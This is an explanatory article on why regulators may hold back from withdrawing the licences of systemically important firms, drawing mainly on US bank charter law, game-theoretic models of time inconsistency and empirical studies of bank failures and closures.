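# Regulatory forbearance toward systemically important firms facing licence withdrawal

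## What is licence withdrawal, and what counts as forbearance?

A licence is official permission without which a firm may not carry on an activity. Banks, casinos and audit firms all need one. The authority that grants a licence can usually withdraw it, by revoking it, refusing to renew it or suspending it indefinitely. Forbearance is a regulator's choice to delay or not use a sanction that the rules allow and the facts would justify. An old worry is that a regulator may let a very large firm keep its licence whatever the firm has done, because closing it would harm employees, customers and trading partners who did nothing wrong (lawyers call such harm collateral consequences). Most of the evidence comes from banking, but any government with the power to stop an AI developer from training or releasing a model would face the same problem.

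Licence withdrawal, unlike other sanctions, ends a firm's right to do the licensed business. A firm that pays a fine stays open, as does a firm under a corrective order, though with constraints. In US banking the main corrective order is the cease-and-desist order, which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, issues to national banks. Under the OCC's internal policy manual, *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026), such an order can make a bank stop a practice, repay customers, hire qualified officers or limit its growth, and the OCC can enforce it in federal court. A criminal court can convict and punish a firm but does not run the licensing system, so a regulator still has to decide whether the firm may go on trading. The OCC's public list of formal actions, *Enforcement Action Types*, includes capital directives and bans on individual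 bankers but not licence withdrawal. The OCC deals with closure separately, as part of resolution.

### How a US national bank loses its charter

A US bank's licence is its charter. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters national banks, and the states charter the rest. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and handles bank failures. According to its *Depository Institution Resolutions Handbook*, a firm without a charter can neither conduct the business of banking nor obtain federal deposit insurance.

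Under the U.S. Code's *Appointment of receiver for a national bank*, the Comptroller, who heads the OCC, may, without prior notice or a hearing, appoint a receiver to take over a national bank and wind it up. If the bank is insured, the receiver must be the FDIC. The bank then has 30 days to sue for the receiver's removal. The section does not require the Comptroller to act, even when the legal grounds plainly exist.

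The FDIC has routes of its own. Its board can appoint the FDIC as receiver if a ground exists and the step is necessary to limit a loss to the insurance fund. It can also terminate a bank's deposit insurance over unsafe practices. Every national bank must carry that insurance, so the chartering authority would then probably close the bank, though the FDIC warns that the proceedings can take a long time. (A separate statute covers the charters of banks convicted of money laundering.)

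Most closures involve small banks that have run out of capital. In February 2012, for example, the OCC appointed the FDIC as receiver for Charter National Bank and Trust of Hoffman Estates, Illinois, which had about $94 million in assets (OCC, 2012). The OCC had found that unsafe practices had drained the bank's assets and earnings and that losses had depleted its capital.

The FDIC usually starts work weeks before a failing bank closes. Once the chartering authority warns of a likely failure, FDIC staff review the bank's books, invite healthy banks to inspect them in confidence and hold a sealed-bid auction. They must then choose the option that costs the insurance fund least. The process generally takes 90 days or less when the problem is a shortage of capital, and much less when there is already a run on the bank.

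What happens next depends on what a customer had with the bank:

- Deposits usually move to the bank that won the auction. If no bid beats liquidation, the FDIC pays each depositor up to $250,000 per type of account, generally on the next business day. Anything above the limit may become a claim on whatever the receiver can recover. No depositor has lost insured money since the scheme began in 1934.
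- Loans survive the bank. The borrower owes the same debt to a new owner, and until the FDIC finds a buyer it collects the payments itself, having written to borrowers to tell them where to send the money, as an archived FDIC page explains.
- Payments can continue through a bridge bank, a temporary national bank to which the OCC gives a fresh charter and which the FDIC may run for two years, with up to three one-year extensions. The FDIC generally keeps this device for large or complex banks.

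The losses fall on other parties, including shareholders, who are paid last. The old directors and the executives who contributed to the failure lose their jobs when a bridge bank takes over. The receiver may cancel contracts it finds burdensome, and the other party can recover its direct losses but not its lost profits. A bank can therefore lose its licence while much of its service continues under another institution's licence. It is less certain how well this would work for the very largest banks, because the FDIC has little experience with them.

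### Two kinds of forbearance

The U.S. Code's list of grounds for closing a bank includes some that concern solvency and others that concern conduct. The solvency grounds are that the bank owes more than it owns, probably cannot meet withdrawals, or has almost no capital left. A bank also gives grounds for a receiver if it wilfully violates a final cease-and-desist order, hides its books from examiners, or is guilty of certain money-laundering crimes of which the Attorney General has notified the regulator in writing. The clause covering other violations of law applies only where they are likely to drain the bank's assets or earnings, weaken its condition, or seriously prejudice its depositors or the insurance fund. A bank could therefore profit from breaking the law at the expense of people who are not its depositors without giving grounds for closure under that clause.

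Solvency forbearance means letting a failing bank stay open, while conduct forbearance means letting a firm that broke the rules keep its licence. A former Assistant Treasury Secretary, writing for the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal association, gives an example of solvency forbearance from the 1980s. The supervisor of savings associations let a number of insolvent ones stay open because the fund that insured their deposits could not afford to pay out.

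Whether a bank faces closure for insolvency or misconduct affects how much any piece of evidence is worth. An insolvent bank has already lost its owners' money, and delaying closure mostly adds to the insurer's losses. A bank that laundered money may be financially sound, with millions of satisfied customers, and closing it would break up a working business. The law also generally requires a bank to close within 90 days of becoming critically undercapitalised, which means that its tangible equity has fallen to 2 percent of its assets or less. It sets no such deadline for closing a bank over misconduct.

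Most statistical studies of forbearance measure the solvency kind, while the worry about licences for misconduct concerns the conduct kind. This is largely because researchers can measure capital ratios and closure dates, but misconduct has no equivalent ratio. Much of what supervisors do about misconduct also stays confidential, as Brookings' *Why is bank enforcement declining?* points out. A finding that regulators were slow to close large insolvent banks is therefore indirect evidence about how they would treat a large, solvent offender, and it could overstate or understate their leniency.

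### Which firms are systemically important

A firm is systemically important if its sudden closure would seriously harm many others who depend on it. "Too big to fail" refers to the expectation that the state will not let such a firm close. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, judges systemic importance by size, connections, complexity, cross-border business and lack of substitutes. Size, connections and lack of substitutes apply most easily to other industries.

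Size alone is a poor marker of systemic importance. JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, had $2.8 trillion in assets in the third quarter of 2019, which was only about 2.7 percent of all US financial assets. A Federalist Society publication treats this as a sign that no US bank is too big to fail, since other firms could buy even the largest in pieces. That conclusion seems too quick, because a bank's share of national assets doesn't measure how many people's wages and bills pass through it, or how fast other firms could take them on.

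One firm's failure can harm others by damaging confidence in them, as well as through contracts between them. When Greenwich Savings Bank of New York was failing in 1981, the FDIC feared that the bank's collapse would frighten depositors at several other weak savings banks in the city. The agency arranged a merger that protected every depositor, insured or not, at an estimated cost of $465 million.

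A lack of substitutes can matter even when a firm is tiny. In 1971 the FDIC lent $1.5 million to Unity Bank and Trust, a minority-owned bank in Boston with $9.3 million in assets, under a law that allowed aid where a bank was "essential to providing adequate banking service in the community". Unity was not systemically important to the United States, but the reasoning for helping it was similar, because the people who relied on it had no good alternative.

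### When leniency is not forbearance

A regulator may have ordinary reasons for not withdrawing a large offender's licence. The violation may be minor, the evidence may be too weak to survive a court challenge, or a milder sanction may be enough to fix the problem. Regulators resolve most cases at banks of every size with milder sanctions.

A bank that breaks a rule and keeps its charter has, so far, been treated as the OCC's written policy prescribes for every bank. Examiners usually begin with a formal notice of the problem. If the bank does not correct it in time, they may move to a memorandum of understanding, which is neither public nor legally binding, and then to a cease-and-desist order. Receivership is the most severe step. At each step, the agency is supposed to use the least intervention reasonably necessary, consider whether managers are already fixing the problem, and have its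 lawyers confirm that the facts support the action.

Large banks are supposed to be treated more strictly than small ones. Under its internal guidance, the OCC may escalate against them sooner, and over practices that would not bring a similar response at a community bank. Practice may well differ, but outsiders can compare it with the guidance. If a large bank gets more chances than a small one for the same fault, the policy does not explain the difference.

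Counts of enforcement actions are hard to interpret for related reasons. Brookings found that formal actions by the Federal Reserve, which supervises some state banks and the parent companies of many others, fell by nearly 50 percent from the years before the Covid pandemic to the years after it. Either the banks behaved better or the Fed supervised less. If it supervised less, its staff may have chosen not to escalate problems or may have failed to find them. Only a choice not to escalate could be forbearance, because a regulator must know about an offence to decide to overlook it. Brookings leans towards weaker supervision as the explanation, partly because actions by the FDIC, which oversees broadly similar state banks, fell by only 25 percent. That is a fair inference about the Fed as a whole, but it does not show that the Fed treated large banks more leniently than small ones, and it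 does not concern charters.

Delay can also be misleading evidence of forbearance. If a failing bank stays open for two months, regulators may be sparing it, or the FDIC may be using the time to find a buyer.

### What a case has to show

For a case to count as forbearance toward a systemically important firm, three things have to be true of it.

1. The regulator had a legal power to withdraw the licence. A regulator with no such power has nothing to hold back, however weak its response looks.
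2. The facts gave grounds for using that power. Serious wrongdoing is not always enough, as the narrow conduct grounds for closing a US bank make clear.
3. The regulator decided not to use the power, and the decision rested on the firm's importance. Doubts about the evidence, confidence in a milder remedy or regulatory capture (an industry's influence over its own regulator) could each produce the same outcome for a different reason.

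The third is usually the hardest to establish, because regulators seldom explain why they did not act. Continental Illinois, the seventh or eighth largest US bank in 1984, is an unusually well-documented case of the solvency kind. Federal regulators kept the failing bank open and protected even its uninsured depositors and its bondholders. The Comptroller already had the power to appoint a receiver once satisfied that a national bank was insolvent, though it is less clear whether Continental had reached that point. Comptroller C.T. Conover addressed the reason in testimony. When the chairman of the House Banking Committee suggested that no one in his post would ever let a bank of that size fail, Conover replied that "we don't have a way right now" and that the chairman's premise appeared correct for the moment. He was describing a lack of workable means, and one could argue that this left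 him no real choice. But William Isaac, who chaired the FDIC during the rescue, wondered about five years later whether it would have been better to let Continental fail, which suggests that he, at least, thought regulators had a choice.

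## Why would a regulator not use a power it holds?

A regulator that is neither timid nor corrupt may still spare a large offender, because closing a large enough firm can do the public more harm than good. The problem is that the firm can work this out before it offends. A small model with invented numbers shows how the regulator's decision and the firm's affect each other, and most published theories are more detailed accounts of one of its terms.

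### A model with two decisions

Suppose that a regulator has caught a firm breaking a rule and must decide whether to withdraw its licence. Withdrawal prevents the harm that the firm would otherwise go on to do (B). It also makes firms more likely to believe the regulator next time, which has a value of its own (R). Against these stands the harm that closure does to others (C). The regulator withdraws the licence if

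B + R ≥ C.

The firm makes its choice earlier. Breaking the rule would gain it g. The regulator detects the violation with probability p. It then either withdraws the licence, with probability w, which costs the firm L, or imposes a fine, F. The firm obeys if the penalty it expects is at least as large as the gain:

p[wL + (1 − w)F] ≥ g.

With B = 120, R = 50, p = 0.5, L = 1,000, F = 150 and g = 100, we can compare two firms that differ only in how much their closure would hurt others.

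| | Smaller firm | Larger firm |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that closure does to others (C) | 60 | 500 |
| Value of withdrawal (B + R) | 170 | 170 |
| Regulator's decision | Withdraws the licence | Imposes the fine |
| Expected penalty | 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 | 0.5 × 150 = 75 |
| Gain from breaking the rule (g) | 100 | 100 |
| Firm's decision | Obeys | Breaks the rule |

The larger firm breaks the rule unless the fine is at least 200, where the expected penalty equals the gain. A fine can therefore replace the threat of licence withdrawal as a deterrent, but only if detection is fairly likely. If the regulator caught one violation in ten, the fine would have to be 1,000, the value of the licence, and might close the firm anyway.

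The expected penalty falls from 500 for a firm just below C = 170 to 75 for a firm just above it, so a firm near this threshold has a reason to grow or to make more people depend on it.

In the model, the firm knows exactly what the regulator will do, which is an important exaggeration. A firm that is unsure of C is also unsure of w, and with these numbers, about a 6 percent chance of withdrawal is enough to make it obey. (At 10 percent, the expected penalty is 117.5.) A regulator that nearly always forbears can therefore still deter large firms, as long as they can't rule out an exception. But each large offender that keeps its licence gives the others reason to lower their estimate of w.

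### Threats that aren't worth carrying out

If the regulator in the example could bind itself in advance to withdraw the licence of any offender, the larger firm would expect a penalty of 500 and obey, so nobody would suffer the harm of closing it. But once the firm has broken the rule, withdrawal does 500 of harm to others and brings benefits of only 170, so the regulator does better to back down. Economists use the term time inconsistency for this situation, in which a threat that was worth making in advance is no longer worth carrying out.

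Martynova, Perotti and Suarez (2022), in *Capital Forbearance in the Bank Recovery and Resolution Game*, trace the general problem of time inconsistency to a 1977 paper by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. It has since appeared in work on monetary policy and corporate finance. Mailath and Mester (1994), in *A Positive Analysis of Bank Closure*, analysed it for a regulator facing a single bank. Chari and Kehoe (2013), in *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation*, find a similar problem for bankruptcy in general. In their model, costly bankruptcy is worthwhile because it gives managers the right incentives. A benevolent government that could commit to a policy would not interfere with private contracts, but without that commitment the hands-off policy is time inconsistent.

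Forbearance doesn't require a bad regulator. Critics often blame lax enforcement on regulators' incentives, and *Towards Time-Consistency in Bank Regulation* accepts that those incentives differ from the public's. But it treats time inconsistency as the more fundamental problem, because a sanction hurts the regulator as well as the firm. Replacing the officials with more public-spirited ones would not change that, and might even make it worse, since they would presumably care more about the harm a sanction does.

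One possible remedy is a law that removes the regulator's choice, as the 90-day deadline for closing critically undercapitalised US banks attempts to do. The deadline came with an instruction to deal with troubled banks in the least costly way, and regulators kept a good deal of discretion over how to do so, as *The Role of Relative Performance in Bank Closure Decisions* notes, citing Mailath and Mester. A legislature faces the same temptation as a regulator, because it can amend the law when a very large bank is about to fail.

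Another remedy is for the regulator to build a reputation for carrying out its threats. In the example, R would have to rise from 50 to 380 before the larger firm lost its licence, which seems a lot to expect. A small bank that sees a regulator spare a very large one learns little about its own prospects, because closing the small bank would hurt few people. The decision is informative mainly to other very large banks, and there may be only a handful of them.

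### When the rivals are in trouble too

C, treated so far as a fixed number, depends in practice on who is left to take over the firm's business. *Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) models this with two banks, each of which chooses which of two industries to lend to. If only one bank fails, the survivor buys it at a discount, and its loans stay with people who know how to manage them. If both fail, the only possible buyers are outsiders, who would manage the loans less well. The regulator wants to maximise the banking industry's output, net of the cost of public money. It therefore lets the survivor buy a bank that fails alone, but when both fail it rescues them if the public money costs less than the output that would be lost by selling to outsiders.

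Banks know that the regulator may rescue them if they fail together but not if they fail alone, so two banks have a reason to lend to the same industry. They also have a reason to lend to different industries, because a bank that survives its rival can buy it cheaply. The regulator can strengthen this second incentive by taking a large share of any bank it rescues, which leaves the old owners with little to gain from a rescue. But owners with too small a share lose interest in whether the bank's projects are good. Where that problem is severe, only a promise to liquidate both banks if they fail together would persuade them to lend to different industries, and the regulator would not keep that promise.

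The result depends on bank size. A large bank gains from being different from small banks because it can buy them when they fail. A small bank can't buy a large one, so it does better to copy it in the hope of sharing in a rescue. A too-many-to-fail policy therefore mainly protects small firms. As some support for this, Acharya and Yorulmazer cite regional US banks, which followed 24 large ones into lending to less-developed countries before the debt crisis of 1982–84. They also accept that bankers imitate each other for other reasons, such as protecting their professional reputations.

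In the earlier example, the same firm could have a C of 60 when its rivals are healthy and 500 when they are failing alongside it. The effect is probably weaker for misconduct, because a rival that broke the same rule may still have the money to take over the firm's customers, which an insolvent rival would not. A regulator might still hesitate to hand one offender's business to another, but that is a different obstacle from the one in the model.

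### The regulator's own reputation

Withdrawing a licence may make a regulator look tough, but it may also make it look incompetent, because the regulator granted the licence and has supervised the firm ever since. The net effect on the regulator's reputation can therefore be negative.

Arnoud Boot and Anjan Thakor explored a selfish version of this worry in *Self-Interested Bank Regulation* (1993). According to Morrison and White's *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance* (2013), the regulator in that model cares about its reputation only for the sake of its career, and forbearance is never the best policy for society. In the small model, closing the smaller firm brings society a net benefit of 110, but a selfish regulator will keep it open if closure would damage its own career by more than the equivalent of 110. Such a regulator may therefore spare small firms as well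 as large ones, and its decision may depend little on the size of C.

In Morrison and White's model, a regulator that wants to maximise the economy's total output and has no career to protect may still keep quiet about a bad bank. Depositors have no insurance and can't tell a sound bank from an unsound one, so they rely on the regulator to have screened out the bad ones. Some regulators screen better than others, and nobody, including the regulator itself, knows which kind this one is.

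Closing a bank can reduce public confidence in the regulator that licensed it. Suppose, for illustration, that people think a regulator is equally likely to be good or bad at its job. A good regulator licenses an unsound bank 20 percent of the time and always finds out later. A bad one licenses an unsound bank 50 percent of the time and finds out in 80 percent of those cases, so it discovers an unsound bank in 40 percent of all cases, compared with 20 percent for a good regulator. If regulators close every unsound bank they discover, people who see a closure should lower their estimate of the chance that the regulator is good from a half to a third. That may be low enough for depositors to refuse to fund the next bank, even if it has no connection with the first.

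Depositors sometimes won't fund a bank that would benefit society, because they receive only part of what it earns and some of the rest goes to the people who run it. Forbearance can then be the best policy. The regulator leaves an unsound bank open if the waste from doing so is smaller than the value of the next bank, which would never open if the regulator closed the first.

How good an argument this is depends on how much people trust the regulator to begin with:

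- If they trust it a great deal, confidence survives a closure, and the regulator should close the bad bank.
- If they hardly trust it at all, with good reason, its banks add nothing worth protecting.
- In between, forbearance can serve the public. Even there the case weakens if good regulators are much better than bad ones at catching unsound banks, because a closure is then partly a sign of skill.

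Morrison and White also suggest why regulators might treat large banks more gently. A regulator ought to put more effort into watching a large bank, so people learn more about the regulator's competence when a large bank fails than when a small one does. It would then be rational to spare large banks and be tough on small ones. By the same reasoning, a regulator should be more lenient towards banks it has supervised for many years, an idea they call "too old to fail". They sketch this extension in their conclusion and do not derive it from the model.

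Morrison and White's argument depends on forbearance being secret. They point out that depositors ran on Northern Rock, a British bank, when the Bank of England announced emergency funding for it in 2007, but not on HBOS and RBS, two other British banks that received secret loans. This fits the theory, although the banks may well have differed in other ways that mattered. Morrison and White also cite Continental Illinois as a failed attempt at secret forbearance. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had known about the bank's problems for some time and had done little to restrain it, and during the run of May 1984 the Comptroller took the unusual step of publicly denying that the agency had sought help for it. Morrison and White attribute the public rescue that followed to fear that losses would spread through loans between banks, and don't claim that their model explains it.

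A regulator may spare a bank to protect its own reputation, but in Morrison and White's model this works only while depositors don't know about the bank's problems. Once they know, the regulator does best to close the bank promptly. The theory is therefore a weak justification for sparing a firm whose misconduct is already public. An agency that closes banks but did not license them has less of its own reputation at stake, and Morrison and White think the FDIC's role in US bank closures may have this advantage.

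### How firms respond to a weak threat

The small model has one firm and one regulator. Martynova and colleagues study a supervisor facing many weak banks at once, where the strength of the threat depends on how many of them comply.

The supervisor tells the banks to raise new capital. Doing so costs a bank's owners an amount c, because some of the benefit goes to depositors or to whoever insures them. If the owners refuse, the supervisor can force the bank to take outside money in return for shares. The owners then lose c and also Δ, the value to them of controlling the bank. Or the supervisor can look away, in which case they lose nothing. An owner complies if

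(chance that the supervisor acts) × (c + Δ) ≥ c.

The bank keeps its charter throughout, so forcing it to take money is a much milder sanction than withdrawal, but it still burdens the supervisor. Each additional bank forced to take money requires more public funds or causes more political trouble than the last, and each additional weak bank left alone adds more to the danger of a later crisis. The supervisor acts against banks until the burden of forcing one more equals the added danger of leaving it alone. This condition has the same form as the one for the firm in the small model.

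This example has 100 weak banks and, again, invented numbers. The owners lose 1 by complying and 4 if the supervisor forces action, so they comply if the chance of action is at least 25 percent. The supervisor loses 2 by acting against the first bank and 1 by leaving one weak bank alone, and both figures rise by 0.1 with each further bank. Martynova and colleagues' formulas give the first row of the table below, and the other rows show the effect of changing one thing at a time.

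| | Banks that comply | Banks forced to take capital | Banks left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 80 | 5 | 15 |
| Acting against the first bank costs 4 instead of 2 | 40 | 15 | 45 |
| The supervisor can bind itself to act against every bank that refuses | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| The supervisor threatens only 90 of the banks | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| The supervisor can act against at most 10 banks, and each bank expects the rest to refuse | 0 | 10 | 90 |

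The second row is surprising because the supervisor acts against three times as many banks when action becomes more expensive. It also leaves three times as many alone. Fewer banks comply because the threat is weaker, and with so many weak banks, even a reluctant supervisor has to deal with some of them. Martynova and colleagues compare this to an understaffed police force that has to make more arrests because more people break the law. A long list of enforcement actions could therefore mean that firms don't take the regulator seriously, which is another reason for caution with the counts that Brookings collected.

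The last row shows what Martynova and colleagues call a too-many-to-resolve problem. If all 100 banks refuse and the supervisor can act against only ten, each bank faces a 10 percent chance of action, and refusing is the sensible choice. Yet the starting case, with 80 banks complying, is also stable under the same limit. Which outcome occurs depends on what the banks expect one another to do. Threatening only 90 banks works because any of them that refuses faces a high chance of action. The drawback is that the other ten know the supervisor will not act against them.

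Martynova and colleagues say that no existing study formally tests their predictions, although they find much evidence consistent with them. They assume that all banks are the same size. One giant bank might use up a supervisor's whole capacity, in which case the supervisor could not solve the problem by threatening fewer banks.

### The case for leaving the licence alone

A regulator may be right not to withdraw a licence. In the first example, closing the larger firm would leave society 330 worse off, and the harm would fall on people who had no part in the offence. That figure already includes the deterrent effect, R, so anyone who thinks the regulator should still close the firm has to argue that one of the numbers is wrong.

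Closure is also hard to undo. Staff find other jobs and customers go elsewhere, so a regulator that later finds it misjudged the firm can't restore it. Several economists have built theories of forbearance on this point, in which waiting is valuable because more information may arrive. The argument is stronger when the offence has stopped, because each month of waiting during a continuing offence gives up part of B.

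A binding commitment to close every offender also does harm if any firm still offends. Some large firm will eventually break a rule by accident, or because its managers failed to stop a few employees, and the regulator would then have to close it and cause the 330 of damage. Chari and Kehoe's benevolent government would accept some harm of this kind for the sake of better incentives. Whether a regulator should do so depends on how often firms would break rules despite the threat, which the small model leaves out.

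The regulator's estimates are also open to doubt. Much of the information about C, the cost of closure, is likely to come from the firm, which benefits from a high figure. The regulator can easily underestimate R, the benefit of being believed, because some of it goes to later officials and other regulators. Both errors favour forbearance, so a regulator's sincere belief that closure was too costly doesn't show that it was.

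Correcting the regulator's estimates may still not be enough. For the larger firm to lose its licence, the regulator would have to more than double its estimate of B + R and cut its estimate of C by almost a third. Reducing the actual C looks more promising. Closure does less harm if other firms are ready to take over the business, or if the regulator can withdraw permission for one activity and leave the rest running. Carrying out the threat may then become the regulator's better choice when the time comes, which would give the firm reason to believe the threat without relying on a promise.

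## Do the data show that large banks are treated more gently?

Governments seem to close large banks less often than smaller ones in similar financial condition, but the evidence for this is limited. In the studies that cover large banks, it is hard to separate leniency from strengths that the data don't capture, and the study that best isolates leniency excludes large banks. All of these studies cover banks that were failing or close to it, and none measures what happens to a large bank that has broken the law.

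### Large banks that failed

Brown and Dinç (2011), in *Too Many to Fail?*, followed the ten largest commercial banks in each of 21 emerging-market countries from 1994 to 2000. Governments held majority stakes in 46 of these 210 banks throughout, and none of the 46 lost its licence. Of the other 164, which they call private, 40 failed, meaning that the government took them over or ended their licences. Other banks bought a further 32.

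In 34 of the 40 failures, the state took the bank over and kept it running. The other six banks lost their licence or went into liquidation, four in Russia and two in the Czech Republic. This suggests that governments found closing a large bank much harder than taking it over, though they were not lenient towards the owners, whom they usually removed.

Governments also seem to have been slow to step in. The failed banks lost an average of 1.9 percent of their assets a year over the period, while the surviving banks earned 1.7 percent. Brown and Dinç infer that most of the failed banks had been losing money for several years before the government stepped in, unless the losses all came at the end.

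To find out what influenced the timing of failures, Brown and Dinç estimated each bank's hazard rate, which is the chance that it fails at a given moment if it has survived until then. Acquisitions make this difficult, because once another bank buys a weak one, nobody can learn whether the government would have closed it. If regulators quietly arranged for large troubled banks to be bought, a study that ignored acquisitions would find few failures among large banks and might attribute this to leniency. Brown and Dinç therefore used a competing-risk model, which estimates the chances of failure and acquisition together and allows hidden features of a bank to affect both.

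The model adjusts for the bank's capital and income, the state of the economy and whether the country was in a banking crisis. After these adjustments, a country's three largest banks were about two percentage points less likely to fail than the other seven. Roughly 5 percent of private banks in the sample failed in an average year. The gap is similar whether size is measured by assets, loans or deposits, and a little smaller and less certain when size is measured by spending on staff.

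Brown and Dinç say that this neither proves nor disproves that these banks were too big to fail. A very large bank may be safer in ways that its capital and income don't show, for instance because its borrowers are spread across more industries. Figures on bad loans, which might have revealed such differences, were missing for more than half the sample. But the comparison could easily understate the effect of size, since the fourth-largest bank in a country may also be too important to close.

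For the United States, Grammatikos and Papanikolaou, in *"Too-Small-To-Survive" versus "Too-Big-To-Fail" banks*, compare two groups from the crisis that began in 2007. One consists of 449 banks that failed. The other consists of 824 that received capital from the Treasury's Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), which in effect subsidised their shareholders. Size did more than performance to determine which group a bank fell into. The statistical model finds two cut-off points, a lower one below which regulators let banks fail and an upper one above which they rescued them. Complex banks were also less likely to fail, especially among the largest. (Regulators had once drawn a line of this kind in public. In September 1984 the OCC said that the 11 largest of about 14,000 US banks were too big to fail.)

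This comparison is weak because it counts every bank that took TARP money as distressed, and some may have been in no danger. If those banks were mostly large, they would seem to have been rescued because of their size when they had not needed rescue. The study's performance measures should account for some of the difference between healthy and distressed banks, though probably not all of it. A better test would compare large and small banks that regulators knew to be insolvent, but there may be too few large ones.

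### When other banks are weak

Brown and Dinç's main result is that governments were slower to act against a weak bank when its rivals were weak too, as "too many to fail" predicts. They ranked banking sectors by how well capitalised the other large banks were, and found that moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile raised a bank's hazard of failure by about 15 to 40 percent. For a bank that would otherwise have a 5 percent chance of failing in a year, that means a chance of between 5.75 and 7 percent, so having weak rivals was far from a guarantee against failure.

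If the health of other banks just reflected the health of the economy, we would expect the opposite result, with more failures where other banks were weak. The effect also remained after adjustments for growth, inflation, interest rates and loans from the International Monetary Fund, and it appeared with several measures of the other banks' health.

Brown and Dinç then tested some possible reasons for it:

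- **Lack of money.** The effect was weaker in countries whose government had a budget surplus or only a small deficit. This suggests that some governments put off dealing with failed banks because they could not afford to, as the US savings association supervisor did in the 1980s.
- **Loans between banks.** A government might fear that one failure would bring down the bank's lenders. The study found no sign that a bank's debts to other banks explained the delay. However, its figures were annual, while banks often lend to each other overnight, so it could easily have missed such a link.
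- **Bad news about other banks.** Closing a bank might make depositors doubt the rest. This should matter less if the bank already has a public credit rating, because the closure then reveals less. Having a rating made no clear difference.

Politics mattered as well. Governments were less likely to take over or close a bank in the second half of the electoral cycle.

Brown and Dinç found that the too-many-to-fail effect was stronger for banks above the median size. This may not contradict Acharya and Yorulmazer's model, in which a too-many-to-fail policy mainly protects small banks, because even the smallest bank in Brown and Dinç's sample was among the ten largest in its country. The finding fits the simpler idea that closing a large firm does more harm when its rivals are failing too. If so, a large bank's advantage over a smaller one is greatest in a crisis.

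### Did the regulators know?

A slow closure is forbearance only if the regulator knew the bank was in trouble. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) checks this for US banks using confidential records of more than 200,000 examinations from 2000 to 2023. Examiners rate each bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient). In the year before failure, 70 percent of failing banks' ratings were a 5, and only 7 percent were a 1 or a 2.

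Regulators also usually chose when a bank closed. Of the 557 commercial banks that failed after 2000, all but 28 failed on a Friday, the FDIC's preferred day. Between 1865 and 1935, before the FDIC began insuring deposits, failures were spread evenly across the week.

Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, was an exception. It was one of the largest banks the Federal Reserve supervised, and it was rated 2. Supervisors can know about a bank's problems without giving it a bad rating, though. The Fed's own review, quoted by Brookings, described its supervision of the bank as "too deliberative" and too focused on gathering more evidence. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist, supervisors were still preparing enforcement actions when depositors ran. It is hard to say whether this was forbearance or slowness, and the bank's size may have had nothing to do with it.

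Correia and colleagues make one direct comparison by size. They find that ratings worsened by about the same amount for large and small banks as they approached failure, so examiners do not seem to have been more lenient with the large ones. But the comparison includes only banks that eventually failed, so it omits the most relevant cases, which are any large banks that regulators decided to save.

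Knowing that a bank was in trouble did not necessarily trigger the legal process for closing it. Only about a quarter of the failing banks were subject to prompt corrective action, the rules that include the 90-day deadline for critically undercapitalised banks. Many banks reached that category on paper only just before they failed, partly because their accounts had hidden the losses. Over the five years before failure, a typical bank's equity fell by about 9 percent of its assets, and roughly 4 of those 9 points came to light only when the bank revised accounts it had already filed. Such revisions became much more common after an examination. A deadline that depends on reported capital can therefore come too late even when it is met.

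Gallemore (2013), in *Does bank opacity enable regulatory forbearance?*, looked at whether unclear accounts make it easier for regulators to be lenient. The study covers 7,435 US commercial banks, 258 of which failed between 2007 and 2010. Gallemore measured how far each bank put off setting money aside for loans it could expect to go bad. He also estimated each bank's chance of failing from its capital and bad loans, and counted banks that looked likely to fail but stayed open as probable cases of forbearance.

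Banks with less timely accounts scored higher on this measure of forbearance and were slightly less likely to fail. Having accounts one standard deviation less timely lowered a bank's chance of failing in a given year by about 0.1 percentage points, compared with an average chance of about 1 percent. A later version of the study, *Bank financial reporting opacity and regulatory intervention* (2023), counts severe enforcement actions as well as closures and finds a similar pattern.

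This partly supports Morrison and White's argument that forbearance works only while depositors don't know about it. Gallemore found that the link was clearest among banks that both lent heavily to other banks and borrowed heavily from them, where a failure might spread. It was also clearer where a larger share of deposits was uninsured, because more depositors had a reason to watch the bank. But some banks that look likely to fail recover without help, and the measure counts those as forbearance too.

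The study is much less informative about size than it first appears. The link between unclear accounts and forbearance was statistically significant for banks above the median size and not for those below it, but the difference between the two groups was not itself significant. The median bank had assets of only $147 million, while JPMorgan Chase had about 19,000 times as much in 2019. The FDIC could have closed most of the "large" banks in the study without any danger to the financial system.

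However, even closing a small bank takes a lot of staff. Gallemore gives the example of the Bank of Clark County, which failed in 2009. It had about 100 employees, and the FDIC sent about 80 people to take it over. In a crisis, an agency with many failing banks and limited staff has a practical reason to put off closing the largest ones, whatever it thinks about systemic risk.

### What a stricter examiner changes

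Regulators are strictest with the banks in most trouble, so comparing banks they treated strictly with banks they treated leniently is usually misleading. Correia and colleagues avoided this problem by using the timing of examinations. At many state-chartered banks, federal and state examiners take turns leading the examination, and federal examiners tend to give the same bank lower marks. When Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, some banks happened to be due for a federal examination and others for a state one. The two groups had looked much alike before the crisis.

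Examiners were short of time during the crisis and concentrated on banks they had already identified as troubled, so a bank that got a strict examiner for its early examination tended to get more scrutiny for years. The table shows the estimated effects of that early strictness on about 3,600 banks up to the end of 2013.

| | Average bank in the sample | Effect of a stricter examiner |
|---|---|---|
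| Chance of a public enforcement action | 18% | 5.7 percentage points higher |
| Chance of failing | 3.4% | 3.2 percentage points higher |
| Time from Lehman's failure to closure, for banks that failed | 962 days | 432 days shorter |
| Loss to the insurance fund as a share of assets, for banks that failed | 22% | 9 percentage points lower |
| Growth in lending | 14% | 5.8 percentage points lower |

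The effect on failure is almost as large as the average failure rate, which means that some banks that stayed open under a lenient examiner would have closed under a strict one. This is good evidence of solvency forbearance if we accept the strict examiners' standards. Correia and colleagues do not claim that those standards were right, and they say their results can't show whether US supervision as a whole is too strict or too lenient.

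The figures for time and cost are less reliable, because they come from only 116 failures and the cost figure is only marginally significant. Correia and colleagues roughly estimate that faster action by regulators accounts for at most a third of the insurance fund's saving. Strict examiners also made banks pay less in dividends, and they probably closed some banks that were in better shape to begin with.

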